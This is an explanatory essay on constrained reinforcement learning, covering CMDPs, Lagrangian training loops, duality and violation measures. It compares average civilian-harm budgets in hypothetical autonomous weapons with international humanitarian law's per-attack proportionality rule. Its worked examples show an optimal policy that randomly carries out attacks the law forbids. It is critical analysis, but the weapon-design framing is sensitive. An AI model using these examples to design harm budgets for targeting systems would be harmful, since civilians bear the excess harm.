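# Average harm limits in constrained reinforcement learning and the law's rule that every attack be proportionate

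## Learned weapon policies and the law's rule on civilian harm

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a computer program, by trial and error, to pursue a goal while keeping some measured harm below a limit. In its standard form, the limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run may exceed it. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies its limit to each attack. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Both limits are relevant when engineers consider training a weapon that selects its own targets.

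### Reward, cost and policy

Suppose a small robot delivers parcels along city pavements. At each moment its software holds a description of the situation, called the state, which includes the robot's position, the number of parcels left and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The software then picks an action, such as speeding up, turning or stopping, which changes the state. The designers assign a reward to results they want, such as one point for each parcel that arrives, and a cost to results they want to keep rare, such as one unit for each collision with a pedestrian. A mission, called an episode in the technical literature, is one whole run, from leaving the depot to returning.

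The policy is the rule that picks the action in each state. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define it as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions, so the same situation may lead to a turn on one occasion and a stop on another. Instead of writing this rule by hand, developers use a training program that runs many missions, often in simulation, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Training usually aims to maximize the expected total reward, which is the sum of rewards over a mission, averaged over all the ways the mission could go. Later rewards often count somewhat less than early ones. The method therefore usually relies on an average even before a limit on harm is added.

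The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose the robot can learn two styles of driving. The fast style delivers 40 parcels per mission and causes 0.5 collisions on average, while the careful style delivers 30 and causes 0.1. If each parcel earns one point and each collision loses *w* points, the fast style scores 40 − 0.5*w* and the careful style scores 30 − 0.1*w*, so the careful style scores higher only when *w* exceeds 25. A designer who wants no more than one collision in ten missions cannot work out this threshold from that limit alone, because it depends on how both styles perform, which the designer discovers only by training them. The threshold also changes with the reward. If each parcel earns two points, the threshold doubles to 50, and a penalty of 30, which used to produce careful driving, now produces fast driving.

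A separate limit spares the designer this guesswork. The designer sets a budget of 0.1 collisions per mission, and the training program looks for the policy that earns the most reward within it. The budget keeps its meaning when parcels change in value, and an outsider can check it against the records of past missions. Common training methods still use an exchange rate between parcels and collisions, because they work by finding a penalty weight at which the budget holds, but nobody has to choose that weight in advance.

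Drawing on an earlier review by Liu and colleagues, Kushwaha and Biron separate cumulative constraints, which concern long-term costs, from instantaneous ones, which concern their short-term effect. An average limit is cumulative, so very uneven results can satisfy it. A hundred missions with ten collisions in total average 0.1 collisions per mission, whether ten missions had one collision each or a single mission had all ten. Kushwaha and Biron themselves adopt a stricter definition of safety than an average limit can ensure, counting a system as safe only if it never enters an unsafe state.

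In a weapon, the state would be the sensor readings, and the actions would include moving on, waiting and striking. Reward would represent military results, such as destroying a radar, and cost would be a numerical measure of dead and injured civilians and damaged civilian property. The budget would be the average civilian harm per mission that the designers or the armed force had decided to accept.

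### The proportionality rule

The main treaty text for the proportionality rule is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if it "may be expected to cause incidental" death or injury among civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "refrain from deciding to launch any attack" that fails this test. Both provisions use the singular "attack", and neither mentions a total or an average across attacks.

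The rule also binds states that never joined the Protocol, because it is part of customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), a chapter of a study of that law, found that state practice establishes the rule both for wars between states and for conflicts within them. Rule 14 keeps the treaty's test and prohibits launching an attack that fails it. At the conference that adopted the Protocol, France voted against Article 51 because it thought paragraph 5 was so complex that it would hamper defence against an invader, but it entered no reservation to the provision when it later ratified. Mexico held that the article was too essential for any state to make reservations to it.

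Incidental harm is harm that civilians or civilian objects suffer from an attack on a military objective, meaning something the attacker may lawfully target. If a missile aimed at an ammunition store kills the family next door, their deaths are incidental. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* includes indirect effects, however distant or delayed, as long as the attack causes them and the attacker could reasonably foresee them. On this reading, patients who die because a strike cut the power to their hospital would count. A simulator that counted harm only to people within some radius of the explosion would therefore leave out some of the harm the law covers.

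The words "concrete and direct" limit which military advantages can be weighed against civilian harm. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of around twenty experts, collects the main readings of the phrase. In the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, it means an advantage that is substantial and relatively close, which excludes advantages that are hardly perceptible or that appear only in the long term. The British military manual similarly says the advantage must be identifiable and quantifiable and must flow directly from the attack. The advantage must also be military, so political or economic gains do not count, and neither does a fall in the morale of the enemy's population. Probability matters too, because an attacker can hardly claim to anticipate a result that the attack is very unlikely to bring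 about.

The law sets no number for "excessive" civilian harm. An attacker must weigh lives and homes against military gain, and according to an Israeli military manual that Gisel quotes, there is no set formula and the matter is one of degree. The Israeli High Court of Justice gave the example of a sniper who shoots at soldiers or civilians from his porch. Shooting back is proportionate even if a civilian is harmed, but bombing the building from the air and harming scores of residents and passers-by is not. Germany's Federal Prosecutor General, examining an attack on fuel tankers, concluded that even dozens of expected civilian casualties would not have been out of proportion to destroying the tankers and killing high-level Taliban. The German opinion is open to dispute, but the two examples together suggest that a casualty count alone could not settle whether an attack is excessive, because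 the answer also depends on what the attacker stands to gain and what other means could achieve it.

The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive". The experts at the 2016 meeting agreed that this higher threshold belongs to criminal law and that plain "excessive" is the standard for the conduct of armed forces. The attacker must judge on the information reasonably available at the time, so causing more harm than expected does not by itself prove a breach. Under the 1987 commentary, the interests of the civilian population take priority when the attacker is in real doubt.

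Proportionality differs from the principle of distinction, which limits what an attacker may target. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. According to the ICRC's casebook on the law of war, only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting and military objectives may be targeted directly, and even an attack on one of these may not have an excessive incidental impact. A deliberate attack on any other civilian is unlawful however great the military advantage, because proportionality applies only to attacks on lawful targets.

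Suppose a weapon attacks an enemy radar and kills a bystander on one mission, and on another kills a farmer whose tractor its software mistook for an armoured vehicle. A cost that adds up civilian deaths records one unit each time. Legally, the first death raises a question of proportionality, while the second raises questions about whether the weapon can be aimed at military objectives. A designer who sets a single budget for both deaths therefore merges two rules, only one of which involves weighing harm against military advantage.

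### Activation and strike

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or some other signal, and it applies force when the signal matches a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it covers landmines. It excludes missiles that lock on to a target an operator has already chosen, however sophisticated their software, and drones that only navigate by themselves. Most autonomous weapons in service have narrow tasks. Armed forces typically use them against radars, warships and incoming missiles, mainly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who is watching and can intervene.

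Activation sets such a weapon working, and each application of force that follows, perhaps seconds or hours later, is a strike. A gunner who fires at a particular building can look at the street first, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific object it will hit, and will probably not know exactly where or when it will strike or who will be nearby. Expected civilian harm depends on these facts, and so does the military advantage, since destroying the same vehicle may matter a great deal one day and very little the next.

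The ICRC concludes that when activating a weapon, a commander must assess the lawfulness of every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for foreseeable changes during that time. It considers this possible only under strict constraints on the targets and the surroundings. It also holds that each strike must comply with the rules on attacks, although lawyers disagree about whether several strikes after one activation count as one attack or many. A learned policy makes the commander's assessment harder in one respect, because it fixes before the mission begins how the weapon will respond to situations the commander has not seen. If its designers trained it under an average limit, the resulting assurance applies to missions in general rather than to the particular mission the commander must assess.

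Weapons that select their own targets are already used in war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, reported that a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. An operator had reportedly programmed its course to the station, while software on board picked the final target. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators, who found drones of this type that had no antenna for an operator's signals and contained readable code for the kinds of object to attack. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians, and Outlook India noted that Russia had not publicly confirmed the account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building before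 reaching the target its software had selected, and exploded near people sheltering below.

Weapons that select their own targets could be trained under an average harm limit, but the Zaporizhzhia drone is not evidence that anyone has fielded a weapon trained this way. Accounts of the drone describe software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. They mention neither a reward nor a budget for civilian harm, and a program can learn to recognise objects from labelled pictures without trial-and-error training. The legal problem arises before such a weapon reaches the field, because Article 36 of the ICRC's text of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a weapon with a learned policy, the state would have to determine whether a limit on average civilian harm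 over many missions can satisfy a rule that forbids any attack expected to cause excessive harm.

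## How average harm limits are written and trained

### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually write an average limit as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework they credit to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It extends the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost for each action in each state and a limit *d* on the expected total cost.

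Let R(π) be the expected total reward of a mission under the policy π, and C(π) its expected total cost. Over the steps of a mission, numbered from 0,

R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *c* the cost at each step, and E is the average over all the ways the mission could go. The designer's problem is to

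maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ *d*.

Many versions discount both costs and rewards at later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost at the hundredth step counts about 37% as much as the same cost at the first. Discounting makes sense for a reward that designers want early, but it is hard to justify when the cost is the number of civilians killed.

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, so a designer could limit incidental harm separately from strikes on misidentified civilians. Both limits would still apply to averages. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe limiting the expected total cost as one of the most popular of seven common ways to write a safety constraint (another limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state). They attribute this partly to convenience.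 Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so a program can combine the two into a single score and use ordinary training methods on it.

### The Lagrangian and the training loop

A budget on total harm makes the right choice in one situation depend on choices in others. A delivery robot that slows down near schools can drive faster elsewhere and still have the same average number of collisions. Standard methods for ordinary decision processes find the best action state by state, working back from the end of the mission. The principle behind these methods does not hold for CMDPs (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

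The common remedy is to replace the budget with an adjustable penalty. The Lagrangian combines reward, cost and budget in one expression:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount by which L falls for each unit of cost. The expression represents the original problem if an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero, which leaves L equal to R(π). The designer's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those within budget.

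Training reverses the order, fixing λ first and then looking for the best policy. With λ fixed, the term λ*d* is a constant, so the task becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is *r* − λ*c*. What remains is to find the right λ, and the training program does this by trial. In each round it runs the current policy on a batch of simulated missions and records the rewards and costs. It adjusts the policy so that actions with a high reward minus λ times cost become more likely. It then compares the average cost of the batch with the budget and updates the multiplier:

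new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − *d*))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. After each round of training, λ rises if the average cost was above *d* and falls if it was below. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) trained simulated robots for 10 million steps, in 500 rounds of 20,000. For the standard version of the loop, they started λ at 0.001 and set η to 0.035. At that step size, a round with an average cost of 35 against a limit of 25 would raise λ by 0.35.

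The delivery robot shows how the loop behaves. Its fast style delivers 40 parcels per mission with 0.5 expected collisions, and its careful style delivers 30 with 0.1. Suppose the designer now allows an average of 0.2 collisions per mission and η is 10. If each parcel earns one point, the program picks the fast style when λ is below 25 and the careful style when λ is above 25.

| Round | λ | Style | Expected collisions | Change in λ |
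|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | fast | 0.5 | +3 |
| 2 | 27.5 | careful | 0.1 | −1 |
| 3 | 26.5 | careful | 0.1 | −1 |
| 4 | 25.5 | careful | 0.1 | −1 |
| 5 | 24.5 | fast | 0.5 | +3 |

The cycle then repeats indefinitely. Real policies change gradually instead of jumping between two styles, but they oscillate for similar reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the update to integral control, an engineering method that corrects a machine according to its accumulated past error. This error takes time to build up and to clear, so the correction arrives late and lasts too long. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the delay makes policies alternate between breaching the limit and being overly cautious. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) describe the same problem in policies that already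 meet the limit. Once a policy complies, λ falls, reward outweighs the penalty again, and further training may push the policy back over the budget.

### Slater's condition and the duality theorem

The loop is useful only if the penalized problem has the same answer as the original one. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never lower than the best reward available within the budget, because the penalty term is zero or positive for any policy within budget. The lowest value of D(λ) over all λ is therefore an upper bound on that reward. If the bound is higher than the reward, the difference is the duality gap, and the search for λ is directed at a value that no permitted policy can reach.

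*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero if rewards and harms are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires at least one policy whose average harm is strictly below the limit. The robot's problem meets this condition because careful driving causes 0.1 collisions on average, below the limit of 0.2. A limit of zero would violate it because no policy can cause fewer than zero collisions.

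The margin also limits how large the multiplier λ has to be. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that the optimal λ is at most the reward given up by switching from the best permitted policy to the policy with the margin, divided by the margin. As the available margin shrinks towards zero, this bound can grow without limit, and training may have to search for λ over a very wide range.

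The theorem depends on letting policies randomize. If the robot had to use one style on every mission, only the careful style would fit the budget of 0.2, and it would deliver 30 parcels. The minimum of D(λ) is 32.5, at λ = 25, so there would be a gap of 2.5 parcels. The gap closes if the robot drives fast on a quarter of its missions, chosen at random, and carefully on the rest. It then averages 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2 collisions and 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 30 = 32.5 parcels. Ding and colleagues' bound on the optimal multiplier is (32.5 − 30) / 0.1 = 25, which here equals the optimal multiplier exactly.

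The proof by Paternain and colleagues generalizes this calculation. It describes each policy by its occupation measure, a record of how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums over this record. Any weighted average of two policies' records is also the record of some policy, which may choose at random in the states where the original two differ. Policies can therefore achieve every combination of expected reward and expected cost on the straight line between those of any two policies, which is enough to rule out a gap.

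An optimal policy of this kind for a weapon might use a more harmful method of attack on some missions than on others, for no reason connected with the targets. Banning random choices might not prevent this. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) notes that policies without randomness can fall short of the optimum when there are finitely many states and actions, but that they suffice when states vary continuously and no single state has a positive probability. Small variations in the sensor readings can then take the place of random choices. A driving policy, for example, could drive fast on one reading and carefully on another that barely differs.

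Zero duality gap does not mean that training will find the optimal policy. In the robot example, once λ reaches 25, the fast style, the careful style and every mixture of them score the same, although some of them break the budget. More generally, Rozada and colleagues note that even someone who knows the optimal multiplier may find it hard to recover an optimal policy. Training may also fail to find the best policy for a given λ. Paternain and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible neural network loses almost nothing compared with an unrestricted policy, but Ding and colleagues object that the earlier training guarantee assumes access to a solver for a difficult optimization problem without showing how to build one.

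### Averages over chance, missions and training rounds

An expected-cost constraint combines two averages. The first is over chance events within a mission. For example, two missions can start in the same place under the same policy, but a pedestrian steps into the road in only one. The second is over starting conditions, such as a crowded market or an empty road. Ding and colleagues write this second average explicitly, as an expectation over a distribution of starting states. The designers of a weapon trained in simulation would choose that distribution, so C(π) would depend on how often they started missions in crowded markets.

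Training can add a third average, over the successive policies that the loop produces. In the robot's cycle, one round in four uses the fast style, which causes collisions at two and a half times the permitted rate. The other three rounds stay below the limit, and the average over the whole cycle is exactly the permitted 0.2. No single round uses the optimal mixture, so the loop reaches this average only by alternating between a policy that exceeds the limit and one that is more cautious than the limit requires.

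Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, called this "cancellation of errors". For the Lagrangian methods they studied, they could bound only the signed total, in which slack in one round makes up for a breach in another. They left open whether stronger guarantees were possible. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the policies of successive rounds, the two ways to measure violation are:

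weak violation = sum over rounds of (C(πₖ) − *d*)

strong violation = sum over rounds of max(0, C(πₖ) − *d*)

Over 400 rounds of the robot's cycle, the weak violation is zero. The strong violation is 30, because a hundred fast rounds each exceed the budget by 0.3 and rounds under the budget don't offset them in this measure.

Müller and colleagues partly settled the open question with a Lagrangian method whose strong violation over K missions grows roughly as √K. They infer that, leaving constants aside, at most √K/ε of the K policies can exceed the budget by ε or more. For a million missions and an excess of 0.1, that is 10,000 policies, or 1%. Their method requires knowing in advance a policy that stays under the limit, and by how much. They consider this realistic in many settings, such as a racing car that can always stay on the track by driving slowly.

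Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, argue for the strong measure with the example of automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm that cannot be "averaged out". Yet their measure still uses the expected cost of each policy. It stops one training round from compensating for another, but it still averages over chance and over missions. A policy whose expected cost equals the budget has no strong violation, even if its last mission caused ten times that much harm.

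How much the average over rounds matters depends on where the weapon learns. A weapon that learns only in simulation harms nobody during training, so breaches matter only if they affect the policy that the armed force deploys. If the weapon kept learning in the field, each breach would raise the expected harm to real people.

### What current algorithms guarantee

Older guarantees often covered only the average over training rounds. Ding and colleagues proved in 2023 that their method's average violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. This does not guarantee that the last policy meets the limit. Drawing one of the training policies at random for each mission would preserve the average in use, but the robot would then drive fast on a quarter of its missions. Tran, Huynh and colleagues argue in *Last-Iterate Guarantees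 for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) that the guarantee should apply to the last policy, because engineers deploy only one.

Zuo and colleagues prove the strongest guarantee for the training period. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, trains against a stricter limit than the real one and shrinks this extra margin as it gathers data. It also adds terms to the Lagrangian that damp the oscillations. They proved that its strong violation stays constant, apart from logarithmic factors, however many missions the training lasts. The corresponding bounds for earlier methods with guarantees for the last policy grow almost in proportion to the number of missions. They also proved that, with suitable settings, FlexDOME's policy after enough rounds has an expected cost strictly within the limit.

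A "nearly constant" bound can still be large, however. The proof allows for the largest possible breach in every mission during an initial period whose length depends on the size of the problem. The experiments were also much simpler than any real task, with 20 states, five actions and five steps per mission. FlexDOME kept violations near zero while two competing methods kept accumulating them. But Zuo and colleagues had shrunk the safety margin to a hundred-thousandth of its theoretical size, because the full margin was too cautious. The experiments therefore show that the idea can work, but they did not test the exact version that the theorem covers.

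Other results concern only the policy at the end of training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which tolerates small violations, from strict feasibility, which allows none. For the strict case, it gives an algorithm that returns a nearly optimal policy. The number of training missions the algorithm needs grows with the inverse square of the Slater margin, so halving the margin quadruples the training. The bound on that number also grows with the number of states, a serious obstacle for a system that works from camera images.

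Tran and colleagues address that obstacle with a guarantee for the last policy that depends on the complexity of the features used to describe states, not on the number of states. For small problems, they also cut the training that the theory requires for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε¹⁴ missions to 1/ε⁶. At an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a reduction from a hundred trillion missions to a million. The guarantee assumes that the chosen features can represent the necessary policies closely enough, and their experiment uses an artificial problem built to have the right structure.

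Neural networks trained on robot benchmarks are closer to what a weapon developer would use, and the evidence about them comes mainly from measurement. Belouadah and colleagues tested their method, CSPO, on nine simulated tasks in which robots incur costs for moving too fast or entering unsafe areas. When a policy is over the limit, CSPO strengthens the correction by an amount that depends on how sharply cost responds to changes in the policy. Its average final cost was below the limit of 25 on all nine tasks. The standard Lagrangian loop ended above the limit on four, and its highest average was 30.5. On a task in which a simulated car has to reach buttons, four other methods ended between 32.7 and 34.8. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so they exclude the worst outcomes.

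CSPO also broke the limit during training. On one navigation task, Belouadah and colleagues counted an average of 66 violations for CSPO and 112 for the standard loop. On a task with a four-legged robot, the counts were almost equal (123 and 122), although CSPO got back under the limit in about 5 rounds instead of 14. They prove that, if the problem is smooth enough, CSPO approaches a point where the violation is small, but they don't prove that it complies in every round.

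Liu and colleagues tested each method's trained policies on 500 new missions per task. With a limit of 25, one standard Lagrangian method averaged a cost of 195.3 on a running task. When they tightened the limit to 5, another averaged 390.2 on a hopping task. Their own approach, SGPC, steers training towards nearby actions with lower predicted costs, but does not check or correct actions once the policy is in use. Both versions of SGPC averaged below 25 on all eight tasks.

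Costs varied widely even where the average complied. On a navigation task, one version of SGPC had a mean cost of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7. If every mission had cost between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could have been at most about 12.5, so some test missions must have gone over 25.

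## What an average limit permits in a single attack, and the price it sets

A policy that meets its harm limit on average can still exceed it on individual missions. Imperfect training can cause this, but even a perfectly trained policy will exceed the limit on some missions if doing so earns the most reward within the average limit. The example below can be solved by hand, and the best policy under its average limit carries out attacks that the law forbids.

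### Four opportunities and one budget

Suppose each mission gives a weapon one opportunity to attack, which it can take or decline. Opportunities come in four equally likely kinds, A to D. The designers have scored each kind for military advantage, in arbitrary points, and for expected civilian deaths. The law has no such points, and the numbers are only for the arithmetic. Suppose also that a lawyer who examined each kind separately would find the expected civilian deaths excessive only in D.

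| Kind | Advantage | Expected deaths | Advantage per death | Advantage − 2 × deaths | Advantage − 3 × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | – | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −10 |

A weapon that attacked every time would cause 13/4 = 3.25 expected deaths per mission. If the budget *d* is 1, it must forgo some attacks, and it gains most by using the budget where each death brings the most advantage. Attacking A uses none of the budget. Each kind of opportunity arises in a quarter of missions, so always attacking B uses 0.25 and always attacking C uses 0.5. Always attacking D would use 2.5, so the remaining 0.25 allows the weapon to attack D one time in ten. This policy gains (10 + 8 + 6 + 2)/4 = 6.5 points per mission and causes exactly one expected death.

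The Lagrangian confirms that no policy can do better. With one decision per mission, L is the average of advantage minus λ times deaths over the opportunities the weapon attacks, plus the constant λ*d*. Whatever λ is, the weapon makes L as large as possible by attacking whenever

advantage ≥ λ × expected deaths,

and when the two sides are equal, attacking and holding back score the same. At λ = 2 the four kinds score 10, 6, 2 and 0, which average 4.5. Adding λ*d* = 2 gives 6.5. No policy within the budget can earn more than this maximum of L, and the policy above earns exactly 6.5, so it is optimal.

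The inequality looks like a proportionality test because it rules out an attack whose expected harm is too large in relation to its expected advantage. If λ were between 2 and 3, it would give the same answers as the lawyer for all four kinds. But a budget of 1 makes λ exactly 2, where D scores zero and the test doesn't determine whether to attack. How often the weapon attacks D then depends on the budget.

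Over 1,000 missions, D would arise about 250 times and the weapon would attack it about 25 times. Those attacks would account for 250 of the 1,000 expected deaths. Whether the weapon attacked on a given occasion would depend only on chance, with a probability of one in ten. Randomizing in a single state like this is typical of constrained problems. *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) proves, for a system that sends updates under a limit on energy, that some optimal policy mixes two fixed policies that differ in at most one state. In the weapon example, that state is the one in which D appears.

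*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, warns that policies that choose at random raise problems of accountability and explanation, and gives autonomous driving as one example. A ban on random choices would help here if the budget were 1. Attacking D every time would exceed that budget, so the weapon's best fixed policy would be to attack A, B and C. With a budget of 2.5, however, the best fixed policy is to attack A and D, which earns 7.5 points per mission, compared with 6 for A, B and C. The weapon would then carry out every excessive attack and refuse all the lawful ones that risk any civilian death.

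### How the budget sets the price

The multiplier λ is the price in advantage that the policy puts on an expected death. To see why it has the value it does, let V(*d*) be the highest advantage per mission that any policy can earn within the budget *d*, and let λ* be the optimal multiplier at that budget. Only one term of the Lagrangian, λ*d*, contains the budget. If the budget changes from *d* to *d*′ while the multiplier stays at λ*, the highest value of L therefore changes by λ*(*d*′ − *d*). That value is still an upper bound on what any policy can earn within the new budget, and at the old budget it equals V(*d*), because the duality gap is zero. It follows that

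V(*d*′) ≤ V(*d*) + λ*(*d*′ − *d*).

Raising the budget increases V by at most λ* per unit, and lowering it reduces V by at least λ* per unit. If V has a definite slope at *d*, that slope is therefore λ*. In the example, raising the budget from 1 to 1.1 lets the weapon attack D 14% of the time instead of 10%. Advantage per mission rises from 6.5 to 6.7, which is two points for each additional expected death.

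Economists call this slope the shadow price. In *Applications of a constrained mechanics methodology in economics* (2011), it is the most a factory manager would pay to run a production line for one more hour. Here, a planner would give up as much as two points of advantage for permission to cause one more civilian death. Work on decision processes uses the same interpretation. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) interprets the multipliers as prices, and *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a question-answering system with limits on search and computing effort, notes that raising a multiplier works like raising the price of the limited resource. In missions with several decisions, the same λ applies throughout, but the comparison must include the later advantage and harm that follow from each action.

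Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, checked the result on a problem in which a firm may replace its engines only so often. The multiplier was 6.0909, and small changes to the replacement budget changed the best return at the same rate. A policy learned by trial and error may use a somewhat different multiplier. In another of Rawat's examples, a factory had to keep its carbon emissions within a budget. The exact shadow price was 1.20, but the learning program settled at about 1.40. Its policy kept emissions below the budget and earned less than the best policy. The exchange rate in a weapon's trained policy could therefore differ from the one implied by the budget the armed force approved.

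In the four-opportunity example, the price falls in steps as the budget grows. It is 8 up to a budget of 0.25, where an additional death allows more attacks on B. It is 3 from 0.25 to 0.75, where the additional attacks are on C, and 2 from 0.75 to 3.25, where they are on D. Above 3.25, the weapon attacks everything and the price is zero. Paternain and colleagues prove that V is concave in general, so raising the budget never raises the price.

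At a budget of exactly 0.75, there is no single price, and every multiplier from 2 to 3 is optimal. A slightly larger budget gains two points per additional death, while a slightly smaller one loses three points per death avoided. According to *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019), any multiplier is an upper bound on the shadow price in such cases, so the smallest is the best estimate. At this budget the weapon always attacks A, B and C and never D, which happens to match the lawyer's judgement. Designers could choose 0.75 to get this result only if they already knew which attacks were lawful and how often each would arise.

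The price also depends on how the designers score advantage. Doubling every score doubles λ, as it did for the delivery robot, and leaves the weapon's behaviour unchanged. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test that weights language models' errors by their consequences, shows how hard it is to do without a budget. Its developers derived the relative weights of errors from comparisons between cases, but they had to choose the absolute scale, and they gave the median error twice the weight of a correct answer. But a budget does not protect against errors in relative scores. If the designers wrongly scored D at 35 points instead of 20, D would offer 3.5 points per death and rank above C. With a budget of 1, the weapon would then attack D 30% of the time and never attack C.

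### The same attack under different conditions

If the armed force halves the budget to 0.5 and changes nothing else, attacks on B use 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 is enough for half of the attacks on C. The price rises to 3, at which C scores zero and D scores −10. The weapon never attacks D, as the law requires, but it also skips half of the lawful attacks on C.

Suppose the budget is 1 again, but three quarters of missions offer A and one quarter offer D. Attacks on A cause no deaths, so the whole budget is available for D. Attacking D every time would cause an average of 2.5 deaths per mission, so the weapon attacks it 40% of the time. D is as common as before and the price is still 2, but the weapon attacks D four times as often because B and C no longer use up most of the budget.

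If D arises in only 5% of missions and A in the other 95%, even a weapon that attacks every time causes 0.5 expected deaths per mission. The limit is slack, meaning that the best policy does not use all of the budget. The price is then zero because of a general rule called complementary slackness. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) states that, for policies that may randomize, the multiplier times the difference between cost and budget is zero at the optimum. If some of the budget is left over, the multiplier, which is the price, must be zero. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) describes the same case for marketing budgets, where the problem becomes unconstrained if even the costliest policy stays within budget.

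| Opportunities | Budget | Price λ | Share of D attacked | Advantage per mission | Expected deaths per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D equally likely | 1 | 2 | 10% | 6.5 | 1 |
| A, B, C and D equally likely | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 5.25 | 0.5 |
| 75% A, 25% D | 1 | 2 | 40% | 9.5 | 1 |
| 95% A, 5% D | 1 | 0 | 100% | 10.5 | 0.5 |

D has the same advantage and the same expected deaths in every row, so the lawyer's answer about it would be the same each time. At a price of zero, the size of the advantage hardly matters. If D offered a tenth of a point instead of 20, the weapon in the last row would still attack it every time, with ten expected deaths per attack. Suppose an armed force took this weapon, trained where D was rare, to a place where D arose in a quarter of missions. It would still attack D every time, causing 2.5 expected deaths per mission, two and a half times its budget.

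*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an even smaller example. A system starts each run on the left or on the right. Moving from left to right earns one point towards the goal but loses one point on a second measure, whose average across runs must be at least zero. Runs that start on the right automatically gain a point on both measures, and these gains can offset the losses from moving. When 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy makes the move two thirds of the time. When 90% do, it makes the move one time in nine, and when half or fewer do, it always moves. The best behaviour in a run that starts on the left therefore depends on how often other runs start on the right.

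The weight on harm can even depend on what the same weapon did earlier. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that for some tasks no fixed set of weights is enough to produce the best policy. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. They instead keep updating the weights, or multipliers, while the system is in use, and prove that, under standard assumptions, its long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one.

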